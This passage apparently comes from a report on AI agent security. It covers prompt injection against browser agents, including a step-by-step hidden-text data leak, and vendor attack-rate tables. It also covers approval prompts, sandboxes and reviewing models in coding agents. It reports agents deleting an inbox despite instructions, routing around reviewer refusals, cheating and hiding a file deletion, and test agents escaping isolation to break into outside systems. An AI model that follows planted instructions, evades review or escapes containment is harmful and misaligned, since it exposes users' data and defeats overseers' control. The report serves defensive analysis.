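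Public pressure worked fastest when one company was clearly responsible. Apple closed the address-book gap within months of the Path discovery, because only Apple could change what every iPhone app could read. Android users could blame the app, the phone's manufacturer or Google. On Facebook, many people at risk did not know an app had their data, so they could not complain or leave. Switching to a competitor would not have recovered data already collected by a quiz app that a friend had used.

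## AI agents in the web browser

When a user types a request, an AI agent in a web browser opens pages, reads them, clicks buttons and fills in forms under the user's logins. It can reach nearly everything the user is signed in to, such as email, medical records and shopping accounts, whereas an app on Facebook could collect only the data that Facebook released to apps.

The browser still enforces the same-origin policy, so a script on one site cannot read another site's data. But the agent reads the page on the screen, keeps the text in a record of the session, and can later type that text into a different site. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that the policy was never meant to stop people from copying data between sites by hand, because a person chooses to do so. An agent copies automatically, and the browser cannot tell whether the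 user wanted it to.

### How prompt injection works

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in material that an AI model reads, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. This works because the user's request and a web page's contents both reach the model as text, and the model does not always distinguish between them. Office could disable a document's macros and still display its words, but a browser agent has no equivalent setting because the attack is in the words.

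Suppose someone uses an agent for two small errands.

1. The user asks when a pharmacy order will arrive. The agent opens the pharmacy's site, where the user is already signed in, and reads the order, including the name of the medicine.
2. The user then asks the agent to answer a comment on a gardening forum.
3. The comment's author has added a line in white text on a white background. It asks any AI agent replying to mention the user's latest purchase.
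4. The agent reads the whole comment, including the hidden line, and the model treats that line as part of its task.
5. The agent posts a friendly reply about tomatoes that also names the medicine, and anyone can read it.

No script read data across sites, and both sites received what looked like normal visits from a signed-in user. The secret form values that protect sites against cross-site request forgery don't help either, because the agent loads the real form and submits it with the correct value. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) concluded in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that in several browsers the policy is now only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

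Data can also leak without an attacker. Wang and colleagues embedded a page from one site in a frame on another, then asked an agent to summarize everything and type the summary into a text box. The agent copied private data from the frame into the box every time. It leaked nothing when it visited two ordinary pages one after the other, with no planted text.

### What each product allowed at launch

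Perplexity, an AI search company, released its Comet browser in July 2025. The security team at Brave, a rival browser company, soon showed that Comet did not confine its agent to the page the user was viewing. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes how the agent, when asked to summarize a page with hidden instructions, would go to the user's email and fetch a one-time password.

Anthropic was more cautious that August, when *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a browser extension for 1,000 paying users. By default, the extension asked for permission before high-risk actions such as buying, publishing or sharing personal data, and it could not use financial sites. Users could turn on an experimental "autonomous mode" in which it asked for permission less often.

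Google previewed agent features for Chrome in September, according to *Google details security measures for Chrome’s agentic features*. In December, before their wider release, Google said the agent would ask the user before opening banking or medical sites, signing in with a saved password, making a purchase or sending a message.

OpenAI released its Atlas browser for Macs on October 21, 2025, with the agent limited to paying customers. Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling AI a "once-a-decade opportunity" to rethink the browser. A logged-out mode kept the agent out of users' accounts, but users had to choose it. Another safeguard, Watch Mode, was meant to keep users attentive while the agent worked on sensitive sites (Fortune, 2025). The programmer Simon Willison, who had welcomed Yahoo's support for JSONP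 in 2005, wrote that the main defense seemed to be expecting the user to watch the agent at all times.

Since then, the companies have mostly let their agents do more with less supervision. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes for February 2026, the agent had become more persistent at tedious jobs, such as going through hundreds of emails. In July, OpenAI announced that Atlas would stop working on August 9. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directed users to a Chrome extension and to a desktop app that could handle several tabs, downloads and account logins. The new agent, ChatGPT Work, can spend hours on a project without ongoing supervision, according to PPC Land (2026).

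Anthropic changed its default more directly. It opened the extension, still in beta, to everyone on its Max plan in November 2025 and to all paying customers that December. The general release followed in 2026. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* says that Claude now approves actions it judges safe, though users can go back to approving them by hand. A separate model, called a classifier, compares each action with the user's request and blocks it if they don't match. A year earlier, acting without approval was an experimental option that Anthropic did not recommend (Willison, 2025).

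This loosened the default but did not necessarily make users less safe. Anthropic's experiment with its programming agent suggests that people who see many prompts rarely refuse a dangerous one. The classifier may therefore catch more attacks than users would, though how many it catches depends on the attacks.

### Attack rates in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for browser agents. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in three of its tests. The 2026 figures are for models with extended thinking turned on and come from the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks.

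| Test | Attacks | Model | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Claude, in the pilot | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026 | Written by professional testers, 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| 2026 | Same | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
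| 2026 | Same | Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |
| 2026 | Same | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |

In a 2025 attack, the attacker sent an email, supposedly from the user's employer, with instructions to delete emails, and Claude deleted them without checking with the user. Even with the new defenses, 11.2% of attacks succeeded, which Willison called "a catastrophic failure rate."

The percentages do not form a single trend, because Anthropic kept making the attacks harder. With the best safeguards of November 2025, 1.4% of that month's attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded. When Anthropic later tested the model with safeguards from the same period against the professional testers' attacks, 16.7% succeeded. Anthropic had also changed how it graded the results and turned on extended thinking, so the harder attacks may not explain the whole difference. Still, the 1.4% rate probably reflected the weakness of the attacks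 more than the security of the browser.

The zeros in 2026 are a much better result, since the attacks beat Opus 4.8 almost a third of the time when it had no added safeguards. They depend on both the probes, which check incoming pages for planted instructions, and the classifier, which checks outgoing actions. In Anthropic's tests of another model, Fable 5, 0.3% of attacks got through both safeguards, all in scenarios the company considered minor.

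Although no attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios, at the 95% confidence level. New kinds of attack could succeed more often. Attacks also differ in ways the average doesn't show. Without the safeguards, only 3.7% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios, or 8.5%. An attacker would look for those weak points and reuse them, since one planted comment can reach every agent that reads the page.

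Repeated attempts can help attackers too. VentureBeat reported on a February 2026 test in which Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded was 78.6%. With safeguards, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

OpenAI and Google gave no success rates when they described their browser defenses in December 2025. Anthropic's system card compares models from different companies, but on a broader test that covers coding and other tools as well as computer use. The test was built with the security company Gray Swan and government institutes. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 and a 20.0% chance against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The lowest rate for any other company's model was 16.5%. Anthropic ran its own models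 without added safeguards, while the other companies' models may have had some.

### Independent tests

Researchers outside these companies found much higher rates. Wang and colleagues built imitations of ten kinds of website that hold private data, such as banks and pharmacies, and five where data could leak, such as Reddit and Google Forms. In each run, an agent did an ordinary task on a site with private data, then another on a site with planted instructions. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote down exactly the data the instructions requested.

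Atlas leaked in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet leaked in 92 of 150 when it used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Google Forms was the worst case, where Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs, perhaps because forms normally ask for personal information. The researchers had to operate these two browsers by hand, so they ran each pairing of sites only three times. They ran the open-source browsers 100 times per pairing and also found frequent leaks. With GPT-5.4, BrowserOS leaked in 3% to 100% of runs, depending on the sites.

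These figures are compatible with Anthropic's zeros, because Wang and colleagues did not test Claude in Chrome, and Comet used an Anthropic model without the safeguards Anthropic puts around its own product. They show that a product's safety depends heavily on the software around the model, but they don't measure how often ordinary users lose data, because every run included an attack.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner compared seven browsers in January and February 2026. They completed a cross-site theft on Atlas using their own test pages. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet also let the agent read and write across sites in ways that would allow the theft if a prompt injection succeeded. The tested attack loaded the sensitive site in a frame, so it also required that site to allow framing and its cookies to work inside the frame. Some of those are third-party cookies, which Chrome still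 accepts by default. An attack by a framed advertisement on the page around it does not require the sensitive site to allow framing.

Google, Microsoft and Brave engaged with Roesner and Kohlbrenner's findings, but OpenAI declined the report because it did not consider the prompt injection complete, and Anthropic had not replied by the time the researchers published. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits withheld the names of the products it had attacked because their makers had declined to coordinate on disclosure.

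Two later demonstrations suggest that many products remained vulnerable. In June 2026, the security company LayerX got all six AI browser tools it tested to leak data by presenting the request as part of a game. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reports that most of the companies had not fixed the problem. Callahan describes Zenity Labs' demonstration of attacks on five agents, including Claude in Chrome, at the Black Hat security conference in August. Neither demonstration gives a success rate to compare with Anthropic's, but the second is a reason not to treat the zeros as final.

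### Normalization of deviance or staged release?

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that the AI industry was repeating NASA's mistake before the *Challenger* disaster. His Embrace The Red essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, applies Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance to companies that sell AI agents.

The safety rule is to treat a language model's output as untrusted. A model may misread a page or follow an attacker's text, so ordinary software should check the model's output before anything important depends on it. Rehberger wrote that companies instead let models take consequential actions, and relax human oversight when nothing goes wrong. Temporary shortcuts become standard practice, especially when companies are racing to be first. Companies then mistake "the absence of a successful attack" for security. Rehberger saw evidence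 of this in companies that sell agents while warning customers that those agents might compromise their computers. Willison (2025) shared the concern and wondered whether anyone would act before an attack caused serious economic harm.

The warnings fit Vaughan's idea less well than Rehberger suggests. NASA's engineers came to believe the damaged seals were an acceptable risk, but OpenAI was still calling prompt injection an open problem two months after releasing Atlas, and wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved.'" *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) advised users to limit the agent's logins, read confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions. A company that knows the risk and leaves users to manage it fits Ross Anderson's account better, in which the platform owner gains customers while users bear most of the harm.

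The developers answer that they can make agents safer only by releasing them carefully and learning from real use. Anthropic argued that its staff could not reproduce the variety of websites people visit and requests they make in a browser. It began with 1,000 users, told them to avoid sensitive sites, and said it wanted the attack rate much closer to zero before a general release. It largely kept to this plan, though it opened the beta to all paying customers before the general release. Unlike NASA, which had taken each safe flight as reassurance, Anthropic also attacked its own product to measure the risk.

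But measurements can also mislead, as the November expansion shows. Anthropic said it admitted all Max users partly because its results had improved, while warning that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk. Stronger attacks in 2026 suggest that the risk had been several times higher than measured.

OpenAI relied more on fast repair. It trained an AI model to attack the Atlas agent and let the model test and refine its attacks in a simulation. In one case, the attacking model planted an email in a test inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive. OpenAI used such discoveries to train a more resistant model, which it released to all Atlas users. This can fix a weakness before criminals find it, but each repair addresses attacks that are already known. *Building Browser Agents* argues that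 even a tiny failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or banking.

The agents are also useful. Anthropic's staff used early versions to schedule meetings and file expense reports, and an agent can operate an old internal website that no other software connects to. Many of these jobs require the agent to carry information between sites. Customers are therefore often paying for it to cross the boundary between sites, which was not true of most of the defaults loosened in earlier cases.

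Usefulness therefore explains why the agents cross between sites, but not why companies released them before they had reliable defenses. Competition is a plausible reason, which the timing supports but does not prove. Four companies released or previewed browser agents between July and October 2025, and Anthropic said the arrival of other companies' agents made its safety work "especially urgent." That remark could also reflect a real concern for safety, and no internal documents like those in the Facebook case have emerged.

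### Restoring separation between sites

Trail of Bits urged developers to extend the same-origin policy to agents. The table compares four ways of limiting what an agent can reach.

| Restriction | Cost in usefulness | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Logged-out mode in Atlas | The agent couldn't do tasks that needed the user's accounts | No |
| Limited agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox | The agent sees less of each page and can do less with it | Yes |
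| Origin limits in Chrome | The agent may be unable to use a site it needs | Yes, at first in a simpler form |
| SOPGuard, a research addition to BrowserOS | Tasks take 2% to 6% longer, and users see more prompts | No |

Roesner and Kohlbrenner judged the limited agents safer but much less useful. Google has tried to keep more of the usefulness. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes two lists of sites for each task. The agent may read sites on the first list, and may read and act on sites on the second. If someone asks it to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site could be on the first list and a grocery shop on the second. The user's bank would be on neither, so instructions planted on the recipe site could not send the agent there. Chrome would also stop the agent from seeing frames that come from unrelated sites, including most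 ads.

A separate component chooses the permitted sites without reading any web pages, so planted text cannot influence it directly. But the lists do not control which information moves between those sites. If the same task included both the pharmacy and the gardening forum, the agent could still post the name of the medicine on the forum.

Google began with a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent could act. The company said it needed to see how people used the agent before it could balance security against "unnecessary friction." Weeks later, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome with Gemini still met the conditions for a cross-site leak.

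Google also added a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which can veto actions that do not serve the user's request. It receives a description of each action but not the web page. The design borrows from research systems, including Google DeepMind's CaMeL, that keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that controls actions. Chrome applies the idea only partly, because the model that plans the actions still reads the page. Without the page, the critic has less information to judge by. Parker gives no figures for how many attacks it stops or how many legitimate actions it blocks.

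SOPGuard, designed by Wang and colleagues, tracks which sites the agent's information came from. When the agent reads the pharmacy order, SOPGuard labels the text with the pharmacy's origin. If the agent summarizes the order, the summary keeps that label, and text drawn from several sites carries a label for each. Before the agent types anything into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If any label differs, it pauses and asks the user. In the example, it would pause the forum reply because part of the text came from the pharmacy.

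The difficult step is deciding where a new piece of text came from. SOPGuard prompts the model to list the sources it used, because labeling the text with every site the agent had visited would give users constant false alarms. With GPT-5.4, the average overlap between SOPGuard's labels and those of human reviewers was at least 95.5% for up to ten sites.

Tracking information this way also removes the need to recognize an attack. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors for planted instructions, and none had both few misses and few false alarms. WebSentinel, for example, missed at most 1% of the contaminated pages but flagged 6% to 44% of the clean ones.

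SOPGuard cut leaks to zero in the researchers' tests, with no measurable loss in the number of tasks completed. It did this by stopping every leak to ask for permission, so in practice its protection depends on the user saying no. People who use agents to move information between sites will see many legitimate requests, which could lead to prompt fatigue. A request to copy text from one familiar website to another would also look much less alarming than the dangerous command that most of Anthropic's testers approved.

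## AI agents on personal computers and in software development

An AI agent on a personal computer can reach more than an agent in a browser, because it can run commands as well as visit websites. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents, which write and test software under the programmer's own account. Like an Office macro, a command normally has all the permissions of the person who runs it, so it can delete a folder, upload a file or read the programmer's keys to a company's servers.

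Companies limit these agents mainly with approval prompts, like those of User Account Control in Windows, and with sandboxes, which restrict access to files and network connections even when the user isn't paying attention.

### Approval prompts in Claude Code

At launch, Claude Code relied on permission prompts alone. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, it could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) mentions a few exceptions for harmless commands, such as `echo`, which prints text.

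Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. Claude reads the code, then displays a permission prompt before editing a file and another before running the test with Python. The programmer can approve the command once or select "don't ask again."

Anthropic expected this to suit programmers, who can read a command and judge its risk, but prompt fatigue appeared within weeks. Anthropic reports that users approved about 93% of prompts in the spring of 2026 and 97% by August, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to judge, which may explain the difference.

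By June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let certain commands run without a permission prompt. Many of the rules covered every command that starts Python. Such a rule is broader than it looks, because a Python program can delete or upload files like any other program. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether.

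*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. One person's settings let Codex start another copy of itself with every limit turned off, without asking for approval.

### The sandbox in Codex

Codex combines a sandbox with prompts. The table uses the settings in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the product's documentation as of May 2026.

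| Setting | What Codex can do inside the sandbox | Who decides on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read files and answer questions | The user |
| Auto | Also edit files and run commands in the project folder, without network access | The user |
| Auto-review | The same as Auto | A second AI model |
| Full access | There is no sandbox | Nobody |

Suppose the same programmer uses Codex.

1. The programmer starts Codex in the project folder. If the folder is under version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files, Codex recommends Auto. Otherwise, it recommends read-only.
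2. Under Auto, Codex edits the code and runs the test without prompting.
3. The test needs a package from the internet. The sandbox blocks the download, so Codex requests permission to run that command outside it.
4. The programmer approves or refuses.

Even under Auto, Codex cannot write to `.git`, the folder that holds the project's history. The code editor Zed has a similar rule for its agent because, according to Zed, an agent with access to this folder could plant commands there that later run outside the sandbox.

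A sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. An agent that has followed an attacker's instructions can send out whatever it can read if the network is unrestricted. If file access is unrestricted, the agent may be able to escape by changing files that control the sandbox.

Sandboxes can also cover less than users expect. Claude Code's sandbox covers the commands that the agent runs, but the agent's built-in file tools and any outside tools connected to it still run directly on the computer, according to Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*.

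An approved network destination can be another gap. The sandbox for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, allowed connections to Anthropic's servers because the agent needs them to function. An outside report showed that an attacker could hide instructions in a document, along with the key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The sandbox allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Anthropic now also checks that each request belongs to the user's session.

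### From prompts to automatic review

*Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (2026) describes early Codex presets ranging from "suggest," which allowed little without approval, to "full-auto." Between late 2025 and late 2026, the makers of the main coding agents further reduced the number of approval prompts. The table includes Cursor, a code editor with its own agent. Its later settings appear in a copy of its documentation kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026).

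| Date | Product | Change | Default or optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Code | A sandbox in which commands run with fewer prompts | Optional |
| Late 2025 | Cursor | A sandbox for commands on Macs, later also on Linux and Windows | Users could still choose to approve every action |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Code | Auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions | Optional |
| April 2026 | Codex | Auto-review, in which a second model reviews requests to leave the sandbox | Optional |
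| By June 2026 | Cursor | A mode that combines a sandbox with a reviewing model | One of several modes |
| August 2026 | Claude Code | Auto mode for new sessions | Default on individual and team plans |

Anthropic says sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. Cursor's sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than its unsandboxed ones, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (2026). The companies started from different rules, so these figures don't show which sandbox works better.

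Automatic review removed most of the remaining prompts. Trębacz and colleagues illustrated this with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. Without review, the other 720 would each have interrupted someone. The reviewing model approved 713 of these and refused seven. Codex found another way to continue after four of the refusals, so it stopped to ask a person only three times.

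Claude Code's reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. This makes it harder for the agent to persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and keeps prompt injection from reaching the reviewer directly. A fast check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one then decides whether to block it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

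### Which changes removed a limit

Sandboxes replaced many approval prompts with a limit that the operating system enforces. A tired user might approve a command that uploads a private key, but a sandbox without network access blocks the upload anyway. Cursor's users had been exempting broad groups of commands from approval. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company built a sandbox instead of a more detailed system of exemptions. Zed tightened its limits by turning on its sandbox by default.

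Codex's Auto-review also keeps an enforced limit. It changes who reviews requests to leave the sandbox, but the restrictions on files and the network stay the same, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the company uses Auto-review internally with a compulsory sandbox and requires approval for unfamiliar network destinations.

Claude Code's auto mode relies more on the reviewing model, because it doesn't require a sandbox. Anthropic designed it partly for situations where a sandbox isn't available. Without one, a command that the model approves can run with all the user's permissions. Full access in Codex and the equivalent modes in Claude Code and Cursor remove even the model's review, but users have to choose them.

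Anthropic also loosened an enforced limit in Cowork. At first, the whole agent ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with access to little on the real one beyond a folder the user had chosen. No part of the program could grant the agent an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working, so Anthropic moved the part of the agent that directs the work outside and left inside only the code that the agent runs. Anthropic says this had little effect on security because the virtual machine still restricts that code. Anthropic also moved locally installed tools outside, partly for reliability and partly because some of them had to work with other programs on the computer, so the virtual machine no longer restricts those tools.

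### Is a reviewing model safer than a person?

In the experiment where testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six that auto mode allowed. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, Claude had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different work.

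Auto mode did worse in an earlier, smaller test, missing 17% of the 52 real actions Anthropic had collected in which Claude went beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, someone who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

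When Anthropic published that result, it wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the preview, also recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. Months later, after improving the reviewing model, Anthropic made auto mode the default. In tests with the safety company Apollo Research, the share of artificial attacks that the model missed fell from 12% to 7%. But Anthropic's main argument for the change was that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user. The new default can therefore protect inattentive users while leaving careful ones worse off unless they change the setting. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

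Reviewing models also do poorly when an attacker has fooled the user. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee ordinary-looking instructions to paste into Claude Code. One step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server, and Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access could have stopped this, because the request came from the user.

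OpenAI is similarly cautious. Trębacz and colleagues reported that testers had misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless.

### The commercial case for fewer prompts

Both companies openly cite productivity as a reason for showing fewer prompts. Anthropic says business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, and that the mode makes models built for long tasks more practical. Trębacz and colleagues wrote of "large productivity costs" when agents have to wait for people. Customers also want fewer prompts, so usability and commercial pressure are again hard to separate. The companies had a security reason to reduce prompts as well, because so many users were already turning them off.

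Anthropic's August announcement compares auto mode with a competitor, Codex. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, all 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode failed, while 5.83% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with auto mode off, so the difference is mostly due to the models rather than auto mode. Still, Anthropic was using security to attract customers, as Arce's model predicts, while removing permission prompts that customers disliked.

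In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that twelve months earlier it would have "rejected out of hand" the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. That access had since become routine. This resembles the drift Vaughan described at NASA. Anthropic said, however, that safeguards had made failures less likely, though it acknowledged that the possible damage kept growing. It also said that companies now gave up more by not using agents, which is an argument about the agents' value rather than their safety.

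### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, spread quickly in early 2026. Krebs on Security (2026) explains that it runs on the user's computer and is most useful with access to everything the user has, including email, files and chat apps. Its designers meant it to act without waiting for a request.

In late February, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting. It began deleting Yue's inbox anyway. Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. Yue's request was only an instruction, which the model might not follow. An approval prompt in Codex comes from software that holds back the command until someone approves it.

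Other users left OpenClaw's control page open to the internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester, found hundreds of these pages with a quick search. Anyone who reached one could read months of the owner's private messages and copy the passwords and keys that the agent used. O'Reilly's search did not measure how many of these owners had been robbed.

OpenClaw also reached thousands of computers without their owners' consent. Cline, another coding agent, used Claude to sort bug reports automatically. In January, an attacker submitted a report whose title contained an instruction to install a package. The attacker then exploited several more weaknesses to get malicious code into an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw with full access to the machine. The fault lay in Cline's handling of bug reports, not in OpenClaw's defaults.

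The evidence that OpenClaw pushed larger companies to loosen their limits is weak. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced automatic review in the spring of 2026, soon after OpenClaw became popular. But Anthropic was already trying to reduce prompts in October 2025, a month before OpenClaw's release. Both companies attributed the change to their users' habits, and neither mentioned OpenClaw in its announcement.

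OpenClaw is better evidence of what users will accept. James Wilson of the security show Risky Business said far too many people installed it on personal devices without isolating it. They did so even though no large company had made broad access the default.

### Flaws that vendors call expected behavior

Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in 2024. A company might use it to let Claude search a database. In April 2026, researchers at the security company Ox said that the way MCP handles system commands could let attackers take over as many as 200,000 servers. According to Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026), the researchers had raised the problem several times since November 2025. Anthropic called the behavior "expected" and declined to change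 the protocol's design.

The 200,000 figure is an upper estimate of how many servers were exposed, not a count of attacks. Anthropic's reply is defensible, because software that starts tools has to run commands, and each developer can restrict which commands their product accepts. But Ox argued that a single change to the protocol could have reduced the risk in many products. Without that change, developers must each implement the same protection correctly on their own. CORS left website owners with a similar task, and many made mistakes.

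Anthropic has accepted other reports. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, it learned of three flaws that let code run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a programmer downloaded someone else's project to review it. Claude Code read the project's settings at startup and ran a command hidden there before asking whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer.

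Consent seems to explain much of the difference. Anthropic treated it as a flaw when code ran before the user agreed, but it compares locally installed MCP tools to any other software a user chooses to install. This rule is consistent, though it relies heavily on the user's agreement, which Anthropic's own research shows people give carelessly.

In 2009, Microsoft also defended leaving a way around User Account Control, but gave in after users objected. Public criticism of MCP puts less direct pressure on Anthropic, because other companies run many of the affected servers and would have to deal with the break-ins.

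### Gray Swan's cheating rates

When people review fewer of an agent's actions, they depend more on the agent to respect limits that no software enforces. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents. It reports the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) counts as cheating any tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal while defeating its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. It describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

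The table gives results for eight of the models, including some reported by InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
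| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates, so developers differ widely. But Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the developer's name is a poor guide to any one model. Training probably explains part of the variation. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that cheating in its own cybersecurity tests depended substantially on training techniques, not just ability, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

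Gray Swan's test measures what a model does when it has a chance to cheat, not what the software around it would prevent. If the shared storage had made other teams' files read-only, neither Astra nor Gemini 3.8 Flash could have deleted them. The cheating rates also leave out prompt injection, which Gray Swan tests separately, so a model with a low rate may still follow an attacker's instructions.

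Even at the best rate, a sandbox is still useful. A company that ran 10,000 tasks like Gray Swan's with Astra could expect the agent to cheat in about 80 of them. The rate in everyday work may be quite different, because it depends on how often an agent gets the chance to cheat. Asking the agent afterward would not reliably reveal the cheating. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit that they had tried to cheat, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

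## Limits that AI developers set on their own models

Before an AI agent reaches any customer, its developer trains and tests the underlying model and sets most of the limits on it. The developer can run the model in a sandbox with no internet access. It can also publish conditions that a model must meet before release, or promise to pause training if its safeguards fall behind the model's abilities. Software enforces the sandbox, but managers have to carry out the promises and can rewrite them.

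OpenAI's conditions depend on how dangerous a model could be. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes, so it needs safeguards even during development. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can reject under the supervision of a board committee. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model rated Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

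### Containment failures in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards to see their full abilities, and relied on isolation to prevent damage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how the isolation failed. The agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They left messages for each other by writing files to it, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart from one another. They also used it to get onto the internet, where they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

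*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents. An outside company that ran tests for Anthropic had misconfigured its network, which left the models with internet access, and they entered other companies' systems. Two of those companies had not noticed until Anthropic told them. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is a very low rate, but most of the runs may not have had internet access, so the rate is little evidence of how the models behave when they have it.

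| | OpenAI, July | Anthropic, found in its review | OpenAI, September 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was open | A shared service with a route to the internet | Internet access, left on by mistake | Requests to DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses |
| What the agents reached | Parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face | Other companies' systems and a public software library | An outside chatbot |
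| What they did there | Broke in | Stole login credentials and uploaded malware | Asked it questions |
| Human error | Agents that should have been separate shared a service | A misconfigured network | Incomplete filtering, and an automatic stop that failed |

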